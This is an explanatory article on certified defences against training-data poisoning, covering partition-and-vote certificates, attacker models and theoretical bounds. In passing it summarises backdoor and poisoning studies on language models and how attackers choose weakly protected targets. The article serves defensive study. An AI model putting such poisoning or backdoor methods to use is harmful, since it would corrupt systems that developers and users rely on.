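# Attacks on uncertified inputs and forced abstention under pointwise poisoning certificates

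## How a poisoning certificate for one input works

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Models learn from examples, which developers often collect from strangers, such as people who flag emails as spam, review products or publish web pages. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang noted in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that an attacker may need only a user account to get false data into such a system. Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. Others want one particular mistake, such as letting a single spam message through the filter. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers the behaviour they want whenever it appears in an input.

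A poisoning attack can succeed with a small amount of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the training set. In November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of a four-billion-parameter model and then trained it further on clean data. The backdoor survived, and in 92.7% of the tests that contained the trigger, at least one of 32 sampled responses included the attacker's command.

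A defender against poisoning has to specify how strong an attacker can be. The usual measure is the poison budget t, the largest number of training examples that the defender assumes the attacker can insert or remove. A defence that has withstood every attack its designers tried may still fail against the next one, so some researchers look for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

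### Guarantees about averages and guarantees about one input

Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who throws out suspicious outliers and fits a classifier to the remaining data. They computed an approximate upper bound on the average test loss that any attacker could cause by adding a given share of poison. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class, the bound on the error rate was 7% even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data. The bound is approximate because it needs assumptions, including that the data set is large enough for training error and test error to be close. It doesn't show which inputs would be misclassified, so an attacker who cares about one input can try to make sure that it is among them.

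Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, built the first defence that certifies each prediction separately. They were concerned with decisions such as who gets a loan or parole, where a guarantee that the system treats most people correctly does little to help an applicant targeted by an attacker. Their pointwise certificate is a proof that the prediction on one input stays the same under every poisoning within a stated budget. The certified radius of an input is the largest budget for which its certificate holds.

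The certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is correct. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that answers "negative" to every input, whatever its training data. No poisoning can alter this classifier, so each of its predictions has an unlimited radius, but it is right only when the true answer is negative. The same paper presents learners that also certify correctness, but its main setting assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a class of functions known in advance. The defences that follow make no such assumption, so they certify only constancy.

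### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

The usual baseline among pointwise defences is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). It works with neural networks and allows the attacker to insert or remove any examples, with any labels.

The defender first splits the training set into k partitions using a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example into an integer. The remainder when that integer is divided by k is the number of the example's partition. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Many other rules would work, as long as the result depends only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples by their position in a file, inserting one at the top could move every later example to a different partition. With a hash, an inserted example changes only the partition it lands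 in.

Next the defender trains k base classifiers independently, one on each partition. Training has to be deterministic, so that an untouched partition always yields the same model. Neural network training is not deterministic by default, because the result depends on the order of the examples and the random starting weights. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each partition before training and use the partition's number as the random seed.

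For each input, every base classifier votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins, even without a majority. If two classes tie for first place, the one with the smaller index number wins. This tie rule can change the radius by one.

Two other families of defence also certify using a vote. Randomized smoothing, the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, considers the vote of classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels and derives a radius from how decisively one class wins. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved a certificate for bagging, which trains models on random, overlapping subsamples. The radius computed for bagging holds with high probability rather than with certainty, because a defender can train only finitely many models.

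### From votes to a radius

The certificate follows from the fact that inserting or removing one training example changes only one partition, and therefore only one base classifier and at most one vote.

Suppose the attacker makes r insertions or removals. At most r votes change. From the defender's side the worst case is that all r of them belonged to the winning class and all r go over to the same rival: the winner loses r votes and the rival gains r. The vote margin, meaning the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, can therefore shrink by up to 2r. Write W for the winner's original count and R for the rival's. If the winner has the smaller index it can afford a tie, and it keeps first place as long as

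W − r ≥ R + r.

If the rival has the smaller index, a tie goes to the rival and the winner needs one vote more:

W − r ≥ R + r + 1.

Solving for r, and doing so for whichever rival is the most dangerous, gives Levine and Feizi's formula:

certified radius = ⌊(W − M) / 2⌋

Each rival class's total is its number of votes, plus 1 if its index is smaller than the winner's. M is the largest of these totals. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

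Suppose an ensemble of k = 50 base classifiers gives a photograph 33 votes for "cat", 15 for "dog" and 2 for other classes. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, cat is class 3 and dog is class 5. Ties go to the class with the smaller index, so the radius is ⌊(33 − 15) / 2⌋ = 9. Nine well-placed poisons would produce a tie at 24 votes each, which cat wins, and a tenth would put dog ahead by 25 to 23. If dog had the 33 votes and cat the 15, nine poisons would again produce a tie at 24, but cat would win it, so the radius is ⌊(33 − 16) / 2⌋ = 8. The attacker does best to switch votes from the winner to the rival, because each switch narrows the margin by two, while switching one of the 2 votes for other classes narrows it by only one.

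A slightly stricter condition avoids the need to keep track of class indices. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which extends the method to text that a language model generates, requires a margin of at least 2t + 1 for a prediction to count as robust to t changes. A margin of 18 then gives a radius of 8, whichever class comes first in the numbering.

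This derivation assumes the worst case, in which a single poison in a partition gives the attacker complete control over the base classifier trained on it. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that a poisoned partition may not harm its model much. The radius is therefore a safe but possibly pessimistic lower bound on the number of poisons an attacker would need.

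Papers count poisoned examples differently. DPA counts the examples that appear in only one of the two training sets. Altering an existing example, even just its label, therefore counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. The distinction matters because the altered example may hash to a different partition, in which case the alteration could affect two votes. A DPA radius of 8 thus covers eight inserted images but only four altered ones. Jia and colleagues count each alteration as one change.

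The same proof covers backdoor attacks, where the input to certify is the photograph with the trigger already on it. Wang and Feizi observe in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) that this protection assumes the trigger would not have caused an ensemble trained on unpoisoned data to misclassify the input. If a sticker on a traffic sign would make the clean ensemble misclassify the sign anyway, a certificate shows only that poisoning did not cause the error.

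### Certifying from data that may already be poisoned

The derivation started from a clean training set, which the attacker then poisoned. But an operator trains on data that may already be poisoned, and has no clean copy on which to count the votes.

The certificate still works, because the distance between two training sets is the same in both directions. If an attacker poisons the clean set with t insertions and removals, the same number of changes can restore it. Levine and Feizi's theorem holds for any pair of training sets that differ by no more than the radius, so the operator doesn't have to count votes on the clean one. The operator trains on the data at hand, counts the votes and computes the radius. If the radius is at least t and the attacker made at most t changes, the clean training set lies inside the radius, and an ensemble trained on it would have given the same answer. Ghitu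 and Wicker state explicitly that partition-and-vote defences do not assume clean training data.

If the same count of 33 for cat and 15 for dog comes from data of unknown quality, and the budget is t = 5, at most five votes differ from what clean data would have produced. Cat would therefore have beaten dog by at least 28 to 20 on clean data, and no other class would have come close.

It also follows that if an attack within the budget changes the answer, the new answer's certified radius must be smaller than the budget. Suppose ten poisons turn a 33 to 15 vote for cat into a 25 to 23 vote for dog. The ensemble now answers "dog", but with a radius of ⌊(25 − 24) / 2⌋ = 0. An operator who allowed for ten poisons can see that the answer is not certified, but cannot tell whether an attack took place, since a blurred photograph can produce the same narrow vote with an honest training set. DPA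 returns its answer regardless, while a more cautious system might abstain (refuse to predict) whenever the radius is smaller than the budget.

A certificate for an assumed budget of t poisons guarantees nothing if the data contains more than t. The operator can't tell from the vote count how many poisons there are, so they have to base t on other information, such as how many accounts one person could plausibly have opened.

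### What DPA certifies on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50,000 training images, so with k = 50 each base classifier learns from about 1,000 images. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ran DPA in this configuration, following the original set-up, as the baseline for a new method. The base classifiers were right 56.15% of the time on average. The ensemble's clean accuracy, meaning the accuracy of their joint vote without poisoning, was 70.15%.

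Each poison can change only one vote, so the radius can never exceed k/2, which is 25 here even if all fifty classifiers agree. More partitions raise that limit but leave each base classifier with less training data. In the same experiments, clean accuracy fell to 55.84% at k = 250. Against 20 poisons, the larger ensemble still did better, with 34.01% of test images both correct and certified, compared with 19.36% at k = 50. Against 10 poisons it did slightly worse, with 44.31% compared with 46.44%. When Levine and Feizi tried k = 1,000, clean accuracy dropped to 44.52%, so fewer than half the test images could be both correct and certified against any number of poisons.

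How much accuracy this loses depends on the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a model can learn from very few examples, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 partitions, kept 95.85% accuracy and certified half the test images against 448 insertions or removals. For graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items, labels and links are so scarce that *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) typically limits k to around 10 when the attacker can poison both. The accuracy loss is also smaller against a weaker attacker. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every base classifier can safely learn visual features from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and needs its own partition only for the labels. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case kept 89.02% accuracy with 1,000 partitions and certified half the test images against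 392 label flips.

The certified fraction combines clean accuracy and certified radii into one score, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given budget. Most papers call it certified accuracy, but Wang and colleagues reserve that name for a different quantity. The correctness requirement prevents a constant classifier from getting a perfect score. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that a classifier that always predicts the same class would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at every budget. The score also assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget afresh on each test image.

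The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for DPA with k = 50. The third column is the clean accuracy minus the certified fraction.

| Poison budget t | Correct and certified | Correct but uncertified | Wrong without any poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.85% | 2.30% | 29.85% |
| 3 | 63.15% | 7.00% | 29.85% |
| 5 | 58.07% | 12.08% | 29.85% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 23.71% | 29.85% |
| 15 | 33.46% | 36.69% | 29.85% |
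| 20 | 19.36% | 50.79% | 29.85% |

These figures date from 2022 and describe plain DPA. Later certificates are tighter, including the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, *Run-Off Election* (2023), and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026). The 2026 paper analyzes the base classifiers themselves instead of assuming the worst case for each vote.

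The budgets in the table are small compared with the training set, of which 20 poisons make up 0.04%. To certify an image against 20 poisons, the ensemble must be nearly unanimous, with a vote of at least 45 to 5 if only two classes receive votes. At a budget of 15 poisons, more than half of the ensemble's correct answers are already uncertified.

At five poisons, or 0.01% of the training set, the 10,000 test images fall into three groups. The ensemble classifies 5,807 of them correctly with a certified radius of at least 5, so no attacker within the budget can change those answers. It gets 2,985 wrong on clean data. Some of these wrong answers also have a large radius, so poisoning could not easily have caused or removed the mistake. The remaining 1,208 images, 12.08% of the test set, are correct but uncertified. An input is uncertified when its certified radius is smaller than the budget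 under consideration. Five poisons may be enough to change the answer for some of these images and not for others, and we can't tell which from the vote count alone.

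## Three kinds of attacker and who picks the target

At a budget of five poisons, the CIFAR-10 ensemble classifies 1,208 test images correctly but does not certify them. How much this matters depends on how the attacker chooses a target. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has only five poisons to use against 10,000 test images. An attacker who needs just one image misclassified, and doesn't much care which, can target the images with the closest votes.

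### The order of choice

Let D be the clean training set and D′ any training set that an attacker can make from D with at most t insertions and removals. Let err(D′, x) equal 1 if a model trained on D′ misclassifies the input x, and 0 if it classifies x correctly.

An *indiscriminate attacker* settles on one poisoned training set, and the test inputs arrive afterwards. The most damage such an attacker can do is

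indiscriminate loss = max over D′ of [average over x of err(D′, x)].

Subtracting this from 1 gives the worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy on the whole test set that any single poisoned training set within the budget could cause.

An *assigned-target attacker* sees the target before poisoning anything and can spend the whole budget on it, but has no say in which input it is. Chance draws x, and only then does the attacker choose D′:

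assigned-target loss = average over x of [max over D′ of err(D′, x)].

A *target-choosing attacker* selects the input as well, after considering which inputs are weakly protected. Not every input will be of use, so let A be the set of inputs that serve the attacker's purpose:

target-choosing loss = max over x in A of [max over D′ of err(D′, x)].

This last loss is 1 if the attacker can succeed against at least one input in A and 0 otherwise, so it is no longer an average.

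The indiscriminate loss never exceeds the assigned-target loss. On each input, the D′ that does the most harm on average does no more harm than the training set that is worst for that input, so its average harm can't exceed the average of those worst cases.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gap with a test set of two inputs, where the attacker's budget is enough to flip either prediction but not both. If the model is initially right on both, the indiscriminate loss is 1/2, because any one poisoned training set flips at most one prediction. The assigned-target loss is 1, because the attacker can poison the training set to flip whichever input is assigned. The certified fraction is therefore 0%, even though the worst-case accuracy is 50%.

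Two base classifiers are enough to build such a case with DPA. Suppose that classifier 1 votes "cat" and classifier 2 votes "dog" on a photograph of a tabby, and that the votes are reversed on a photograph of a Siamese. Ties go to "cat", so the ensemble gets both right. One poison in partition 1 can change classifier 1's vote on the tabby, so that "dog" wins 2 to 0. But classifier 1 already votes "dog" on the Siamese, so poisoning partition 1 can't make the ensemble get that photograph wrong. Likewise, poisoning partition 2 can cause an error on the Siamese but not on the tabby.

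On real data with a tiny budget, the gap can be small. For one poison on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues computed a lower bound of 68.79% on the worst-case accuracy of the 50-classifier ensemble, less than one percentage point above its certified fraction of 67.85%. On MNIST, the two figures were identical.

If A contains every possible input, the assigned-target loss can't exceed the target-choosing loss either, since an average is never larger than the maximum. With a narrower A it can, because the few inputs the attacker cares about may all be well protected. The target-choosing loss is then 0, even though an attack on a random input would often succeed.

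The certified fraction directly bounds the assigned-target loss. At five poisons, a certified fraction of 58.07% caps that loss at 41.93% on the test set, including mistakes on clean data. By the inequality, the same cap holds for the indiscriminate loss, but the certified fraction does not cap the target-choosing loss.

### Ten acceptable targets

Suppose the ensemble classifies every input in A correctly, so the attacker has to poison the training data to cause a mistake. If every input in A has a certified radius of at least t, the attack fails whichever input the attacker targets. If even one input lacks such a certificate, the certificates don't rule out a successful attack.

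The defender therefore needs a complete set of certificates, and the odds of having one fall quickly as A grows. Of the CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble gets right, 58.07/70.15, or about 82.8%, are certified at five poisons. If A holds ten such images, and whether one is certified is independent of the others, the chance that all ten are certified is

(58.07 / 70.15)^10 ≈ 0.15.

There is an 85% chance that the attacker has at least one uncertified image to work on. The chance that every acceptable target is certified is 57% with three targets and 47% with four. With ten targets, it is 72% against a single poison and 1.6% against ten poisons.

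Independence is doubtful here because inputs that serve the same purpose tend to be similar, such as ten photographs of the same stop sign or ten versions of the same spam message. If the images in a set were always either all certified or all uncertified, the chance of a fully certified set would be 82.8%, the same as for one image. If every possible A included an uncertified image, the chance would be zero. The overall averages are consistent with any value in this range.

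Clustering is probably the more realistic departure from independence, and it helps the defender on average. Suppose half of all attackers have purposes that lead them to easy images, of which 95% are certified, and the other half to harder images, of which about 71% are certified. The overall rate is still 82.8%, but the average chance that ten targets are all certified rises from 15% to 31%. That chance is 60% for attackers who target easy images and 3% for those who target harder ones. A defender who knows only the overall rate can't tell which group a particular attacker belongs to.

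The calculation also assumes that the attacker's purpose determines A without regard to the radii. An attacker who would accept any mistake can choose from the whole test set. DPA is deterministic, so anyone who knows the training data and the code can train the same ensemble, count its votes and sort the images by radius. Even against a single poison, 230 of the 10,000 test images are classified correctly but not certified.

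When A contains a single input, the target-choosing attacker has no choice of target. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data to get his own application approved. Before anyone looks at his file, the best estimate of the chance that it is certified is the share of similar files that are certified, as for an assigned target. Once the bank has computed the file's radius, that share is irrelevant, because the file either is or isn't certified for the given poisoning budget. But if the applicant can vary the sum he asks for or the documents he attaches, A contains several inputs.

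Experiments on ordinary, undefended networks suggest how much the choice of target affects an attack's success. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to make networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, and repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs, while 17.44% succeeded in less than 40% of their runs.

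An attacker can guess in advance which images are easy to attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and scored each image by how often it was classified correctly, across all models and all stages of training. Attacks on images with low scores succeeded 93.83% of the time. For images with high scores, the success rate was as low as 47.28%, depending on which wrong label the attacker wanted. They suggest using the score to find the images that most need protection and to test attacks on hard targets. An attacker who can train similar models can also compute the score.

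### Attackers who choose a group

Some attackers want to cause mistakes on a kind of input without knowing which examples will turn up. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack for this case. The attacker picks a filter function F, which assigns 1 to inputs in the target group and 0 to the rest, and a set of poisons to add to the training data. The target damage is the average rise in error over inputs with F(x) = 1, and the collateral damage is the average rise over the others. A good attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. *Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise distinguishes this from an ordinary targeted attack because the attacker aims at a distribution of inputs instead of known points.

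This attacker has more control over the target than the assigned-target attacker, who has none, but less than the target-choosing attacker, who picks the exact input. The losses follow a slightly different order. This attacker's loss need not exceed the assigned-target loss, because an assigned-target attacker can prepare a new poison for each input, while this attacker must use one poisoned training set for the whole group. If the filter lets every input through, the loss is the indiscriminate loss, and if it selects a single input, the loss is the one on a single chosen target. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly describe their attack as an interpolation between these two extremes.

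Their attacker can only add examples, never sees the training set, and works from a separate sample of similar data. To find a group to target, the attacker can train a network on that sample, sort the images into 100 clusters by the network's representations of them, and pick a cluster. The attacker then gives images from that cluster a wrong label and adds them to the training set. On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images, adding 126 poisons produced a 74% error rate on one group and left accuracy elsewhere about the same.

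The choice of group made a large difference. On an income-prediction task using census data, Jagielski and colleagues grouped people by education, race and gender and, for each group, added as many poisons as it had members. Error rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points over the ten worst-hit groups and by 46.7 points in the worst-hit group. These groups were identified after the attacks, whereas an attacker would have to predict them. The researchers suggest looking for groups near the model's decision boundary, where its confidence is low.

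They also found that an existing targeted attack, Witches' Brew, was 86% more effective when its targets all came from one subpopulation. This makes it more likely that similar inputs are vulnerable together, but the models in these experiments had no certified defence, so the results don't show that certified radii cluster in the same way. The results still give a defender reason to compute the certified fraction separately for each group that someone might want to attack. That fraction is a lower bound on the group's accuracy under any poisoning within the budget.

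### What theory proves about a random target

Learning theorists call the assigned-target setting instance-targeted poisoning. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define a learner's risk as the worst loss that any allowed poisoning could cause on each test example, averaged over the data distribution. For right-or-wrong predictions, this is the assigned-target loss. Their "certified correctness" is the certified fraction over the whole distribution instead of a particular test set.

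They ask which classes of rules a learner can still learn under such attacks. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner, given enough examples, achieves arbitrarily low error with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Their main results are for the realizable case, in which some rule in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. Here m is the number of training examples, and b is the number the attacker may replace.

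If b/m shrinks to zero as m grows, every PAC learnable class remains learnable. Gao and colleagues prove this in two ways, depending on what the attacker knows. Against a weak attacker, who can't see the learner's random choices, the learner can simply train on a random subsample of √(m/b) examples, though this method provides no certificates. With a million examples and 100 poisons, the subsample has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of containing any poison.

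Gao and colleagues' default attacker knows the random choices and could simply poison the subsample. They defend against this attacker with a partition-and-vote method inspired by DPA. In its simplest version, the learner divides the data into √(bm) parts and takes a majority vote. In the same example, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, so 100 poisons reach at most 1% of the parts. Each prediction comes with a certificate, but the majority vote may be a rule outside the original hypothesis class.

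If the attacker can replace a fixed share β of the data, however small, the guarantee fails for some hypothesis classes. In the counterexample, the positive examples lie on a circle at height 1 in three-dimensional space, and the negative ones lie on a circle at height −1. A horizontal plane through the origin separates them perfectly. Given a target, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane now fits the altered data perfectly and misclassifies the target. Gao and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the attacker can push the risk of any PAC learner for such planes arbitrarily close to 1.

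This is a much more extreme version of the two-input example. The two arcs together cover 2β/3 of the distribution, so with β = 1% the tilted plane is wrong on only 0.67% of inputs, and the model would have over 99% accuracy on a test set. But an assigned-target attacker would nearly always win, because it can tilt the plane towards almost any target.

Hanneke and colleagues worked out how well a learner can do when the attacker replaces a fixed share η of n examples. Their answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class, a measure of its flexibility: the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines dividing a plane, d is 3. In the realizable case the optimal error is

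Θ(dη),

which means that it is proportional to dη up to constant factors. More exactly, some learner keeps its error at or below c₁dη on every realizable distribution, as long as n is at least 1/η. For every class except some very small ones, there is also a distribution on which no learner can get below the smaller of c₂dη and 1/100. The constants c₁ and c₂ are far apart, and closing the gap is an open problem.

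This is compatible with the tilted planes, for which d is only 3, because Hanneke and colleagues do not use a PAC learner. Their method splits the data into about 7ηn parts of about 1/(7η) examples each and takes a majority vote. With η = 0.1% and 100,000 examples, there are 700 parts of about 143 examples, and the attacker can alter examples in at most 100 parts. Extra data adds more parts but doesn't make them larger, so the error need not shrink to zero even without an attack. The method resists the attack because it stops refining its fit, whereas a learner that kept refining would eventually follow the attacker's tilt.

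Matters are worse in the agnostic case, where even the best rule in the class makes some mistakes. Call its error without poisoning OPT. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner with error at most

C · OPT + O(dη)

for some constant C greater than 1. They also prove that a deterministic learner can't do without such a multiplier: for any of them there is a distribution on which an attacker forces an error of at least 2 · OPT, up to a term that vanishes as n grows. The budget needed for this can be tiny, on the order of 1/√n of the data apart from logarithmic factors.

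A biased coin shows why. The learner sees n tosses, some of which the attacker has altered, and has to predict one more, which the attacker already knows. A deterministic learner answers "heads" for some sequences and "tails" for others. At some bias it gives each answer about half the time, and near that bias, altering a small number of tosses, roughly √n, is usually enough to change its answer. The attacker uses this to make the learner predict the wrong side. If the coin is nearly fair, a learner that could have been right about half the time is almost always wrong.

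Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomness could help. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that it does. With a randomized learner, the optimal excess error, meaning the error above OPT, is

Θ̃(min{√(dη), 1}),

where the tilde means that the bounds match up to logarithmic factors. For the coin, the learner can take a random sample of about 1/η tosses and go with the majority. If η is 1%, that is 100 tosses, of which about one has been altered, while changing the majority typically takes around ten. For general classes the learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's error on the training data. A few altered examples then shift the probabilities only slightly.

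Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this protection can survive when the attacker sees the random numbers, even though the learner is then deterministic from the attacker's point of view. They convert any randomized learner into one that does at least as well against an attacker who sees its random numbers as the original did against one who doesn't. The new learner draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 whenever the original would have predicted 1 with probability at least r. The data distribution is fixed before r is drawn, so the attacker can't arrange for r to fall where a small change in the data would flip the prediction.

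Their explicit constants show how far these rates are from a usable guarantee. When dη is below 1/4 and n is at least 1/η, the excess error is at most

36 √(dη) · log(e/(dη)).

This bound falls below 1, and so guarantees something, only when dη is less than about four in a million. For large enough n, the lower bound is √(dη)/36. More data doesn't help in the long run, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. Modern neural networks typically have a VC dimension larger than the number of training examples, so a single poisoned example makes dη greater than 1. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, the vote counts are far more informative than these theorems.

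All three papers average over random test inputs. In Chornomaz and colleagues' model, the attacker may choose the data distribution, but the target is then drawn independently from it. An error of 1% under attack can therefore mean that the attack always succeeds on 1% of inputs, and an attacker who chooses the target needs only one of them to be in A. If A consists of ten random draws, the chance that it includes a vulnerable input is at most 10%. If the attacker has searched for weak inputs, the 1% error rate does not limit the chance of success.

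Theorists have a good reason for averaging. Hanneke and colleagues note that nobody can expect a learner with finitely many examples to be right on every input, even without an attack. If A is unrestricted, the target-choosing loss is usually 1 before any poisoning. A theory of target-choosing attackers would have to limit A in some way, and the papers on instance-targeted poisoning don't do this.

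### Attackers who need one particular wrong label

So far, any mistake has counted as a success for the attacker, but some attackers need a particular wrong answer. The loan applicant needs "approve", and someone who wants a stop sign misread as a speed limit gains little if the car reads it as a yield sign. Hanneke and colleagues and Chornomaz and colleagues study the case of two labels, where only one wrong answer is possible. With more labels, some wrong answers are harder for the attacker to cause than others.

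Ghitu and Wicker make this distinction for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They call an output stable if no poisoning within the budget can change it, and valid if none can turn it into a specified harmful output. The ordinary DPA certificate covers stability. They introduced Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) to cover validity, and it bounds the number of poisons needed to make one chosen token win the vote.

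Suppose 20 base models vote on the first token of a reply, with 10 votes for A, 6 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D. Ties go to A. Moving two votes from A to B gives a tie at 8, which A wins, and moving a third vote puts B ahead by 9 to 7. The certified radius is therefore 2.

An attacker who needs D to win must move more votes, because D has to overtake both A and B. The best strategy is to take each vote from whichever rival is currently in the lead and give it to D. Moving four votes from A to D produces a three-way tie at 6 votes each, which A wins. Moving a fifth leaves D with 7, B with 6 and A with 5. A clear win for D therefore takes five poisons, compared with three to change the outcome at all.

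The same count works for any vote. If the label the attacker wants starts with v votes, r poisons can raise it to v + r, and every rival must then finish with at most v + r − 1. The attack is possible when the rivals' votes above that level total no more than r. For D with r = 4, the level is 5, and A and B together hold 5 + 1 = 6 votes above it, so the attack is impossible. With r = 5, the level is 6 and only A exceeds it, by 4 votes, so the attack is possible.

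In the photograph with 33 votes for "cat" and 15 for "dog", ten poisons were enough to make "dog" win. If the 2 remaining votes were both for "ship", making "ship" win would take 16. At a budget of 12, the photograph is uncertified in the usual sense, but provably no attacker can have it classified as a ship. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, A is therefore a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and the wrong label wanted for it. Some of these pairs are safe even though the input is uncertified.

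Ghitu and Wicker found that the difference can be large. They divided a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained a copy of a small language model, OLMo-1B, on each. At five poisons, 70.21% of first tokens were certifiably stable under plain DPA, while for 99.10% no attacker could induce the first token of a specified unsafe reply. For Gemma2-2B, the figures were 45.23% and 98.50%. The comparison isn't exact, because the stability tests used a slightly higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness in generated text. The difference also shrinks as the number of poisons grows. At nine poisons, the figures for OLMo-1B were 45.54% and 54.78%.

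Undefended networks show the same dependence on the label. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate for a single image varied considerably with the class the attacker wanted. They measure how difficult it is to give an image a particular wrong label by the smallest single training step towards that label that makes a clean model assign it to the image. Computing this requires no poisoning, so an attacker who would accept any of several labels can find the easiest one beforehand.

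A certificate against one label helps only a defender who can say in advance which outputs would be harmful. If there are several, the attacker will choose the one that takes the fewest poisons to reach, and that number determines how strong the protection is. In the 20-model example, if B and D were both harmful, the number of poisons needed would drop back to three.

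## Whether an uncertified input can be attacked in practice

Some of the 1,208 CIFAR-10 images that DPA classifies correctly but can't certify at five poisons may still be safe from every attack of that size. In those cases, the proof method is too coarse to show it.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification method as sound if every property it verifies is true, and complete if it verifies every property that is true. DPA's certificate is sound but incomplete. An uncertified input may therefore be safe, which a tighter proof can show, or vulnerable, which a successful attack can show. A failed attack doesn't prove that the input is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed.

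The certificate has slack only because it assumes that a single poison lets the attacker dictate a base classifier's vote. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, this means assuming that one training image among about 1,000 can make a neural network give any answer the attacker wants on the chosen target. Some later methods keep this assumption and derive tighter certificates from the votes, while others calculate how much poison it takes to change each base classifier's vote.

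### Getting more out of the votes

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation trains the base classifiers on overlapping data. The defender splits the training set into kd partitions and trains kd base classifiers, each on d of them. Each classifier still learns from about 1/k of the data, as in DPA, but each example is now in the training data of d classifiers instead of one.

With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 base classifiers and one poison reaches 32 of them. In the worst case, all 32 end up voting for the rival class, and how much this narrows the margin depends on how they voted before. Suppose 20 had voted for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 2 for other classes, and dog is the rival. Each vote that moves from cat to dog narrows cat's lead over dog by two, each vote that moves from another class narrows it by one, and the 10 dog votes change nothing. The lead falls by 2 × 20 + 2 = 42 votes.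 DPA's reasoning would allow for a fall of 64, as if all 32 had voted for cat.

In general, let p be the winner's share of the votes among the classifiers that a given partition reaches, and q the rival's share. A poison in that partition can narrow the margin by at most

d · (1 + p − q) votes.

The defender computes this for every partition and adds the r largest values. If the total doesn't exceed the margin, with an adjustment for ties, r poisons can't make that rival win. The prediction is certified against r poisons if the condition holds for every rival.

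The photograph with 33 votes for cat and 15 for dog had a DPA radius of 9. In the same proportions, 1,600 classifiers would give cat 1,056 votes and dog 480, a margin of 576. If each poison reduces the margin by 64 votes, the radius is again 9. If the classifiers that each partition reaches split in the same proportions as the whole ensemble, each poison would reduce the margin by only 43.52 votes and the radius would be 13. Real partitions differ and the attacker would choose the worst ones, so the true radius is somewhere from 9 to 13.

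On CIFAR-10 with these settings, Wang and colleagues found that the new calculation increased the radius for 37.92% of test images, by 1.18 poisons on average, compared with DPA's calculation on the same votes. An image that crosses the threshold this way was uncertified only because the earlier proof was weak, since the model and the attacker are unchanged.

The certified fraction rose from 58.07% to 61.31% at five poisons and from 46.44% to 50.31% at ten, but only from 19.36% to 19.93% at twenty. The gain at twenty is small because only a nearly unanimous vote can withstand that many poisons, and in such a vote p is close to 1 and q is close to 0. Under the formula, each poison then reduces the lead by nearly 2d votes, as assumed in DPA. The method also requires 32 times as many base classifiers.

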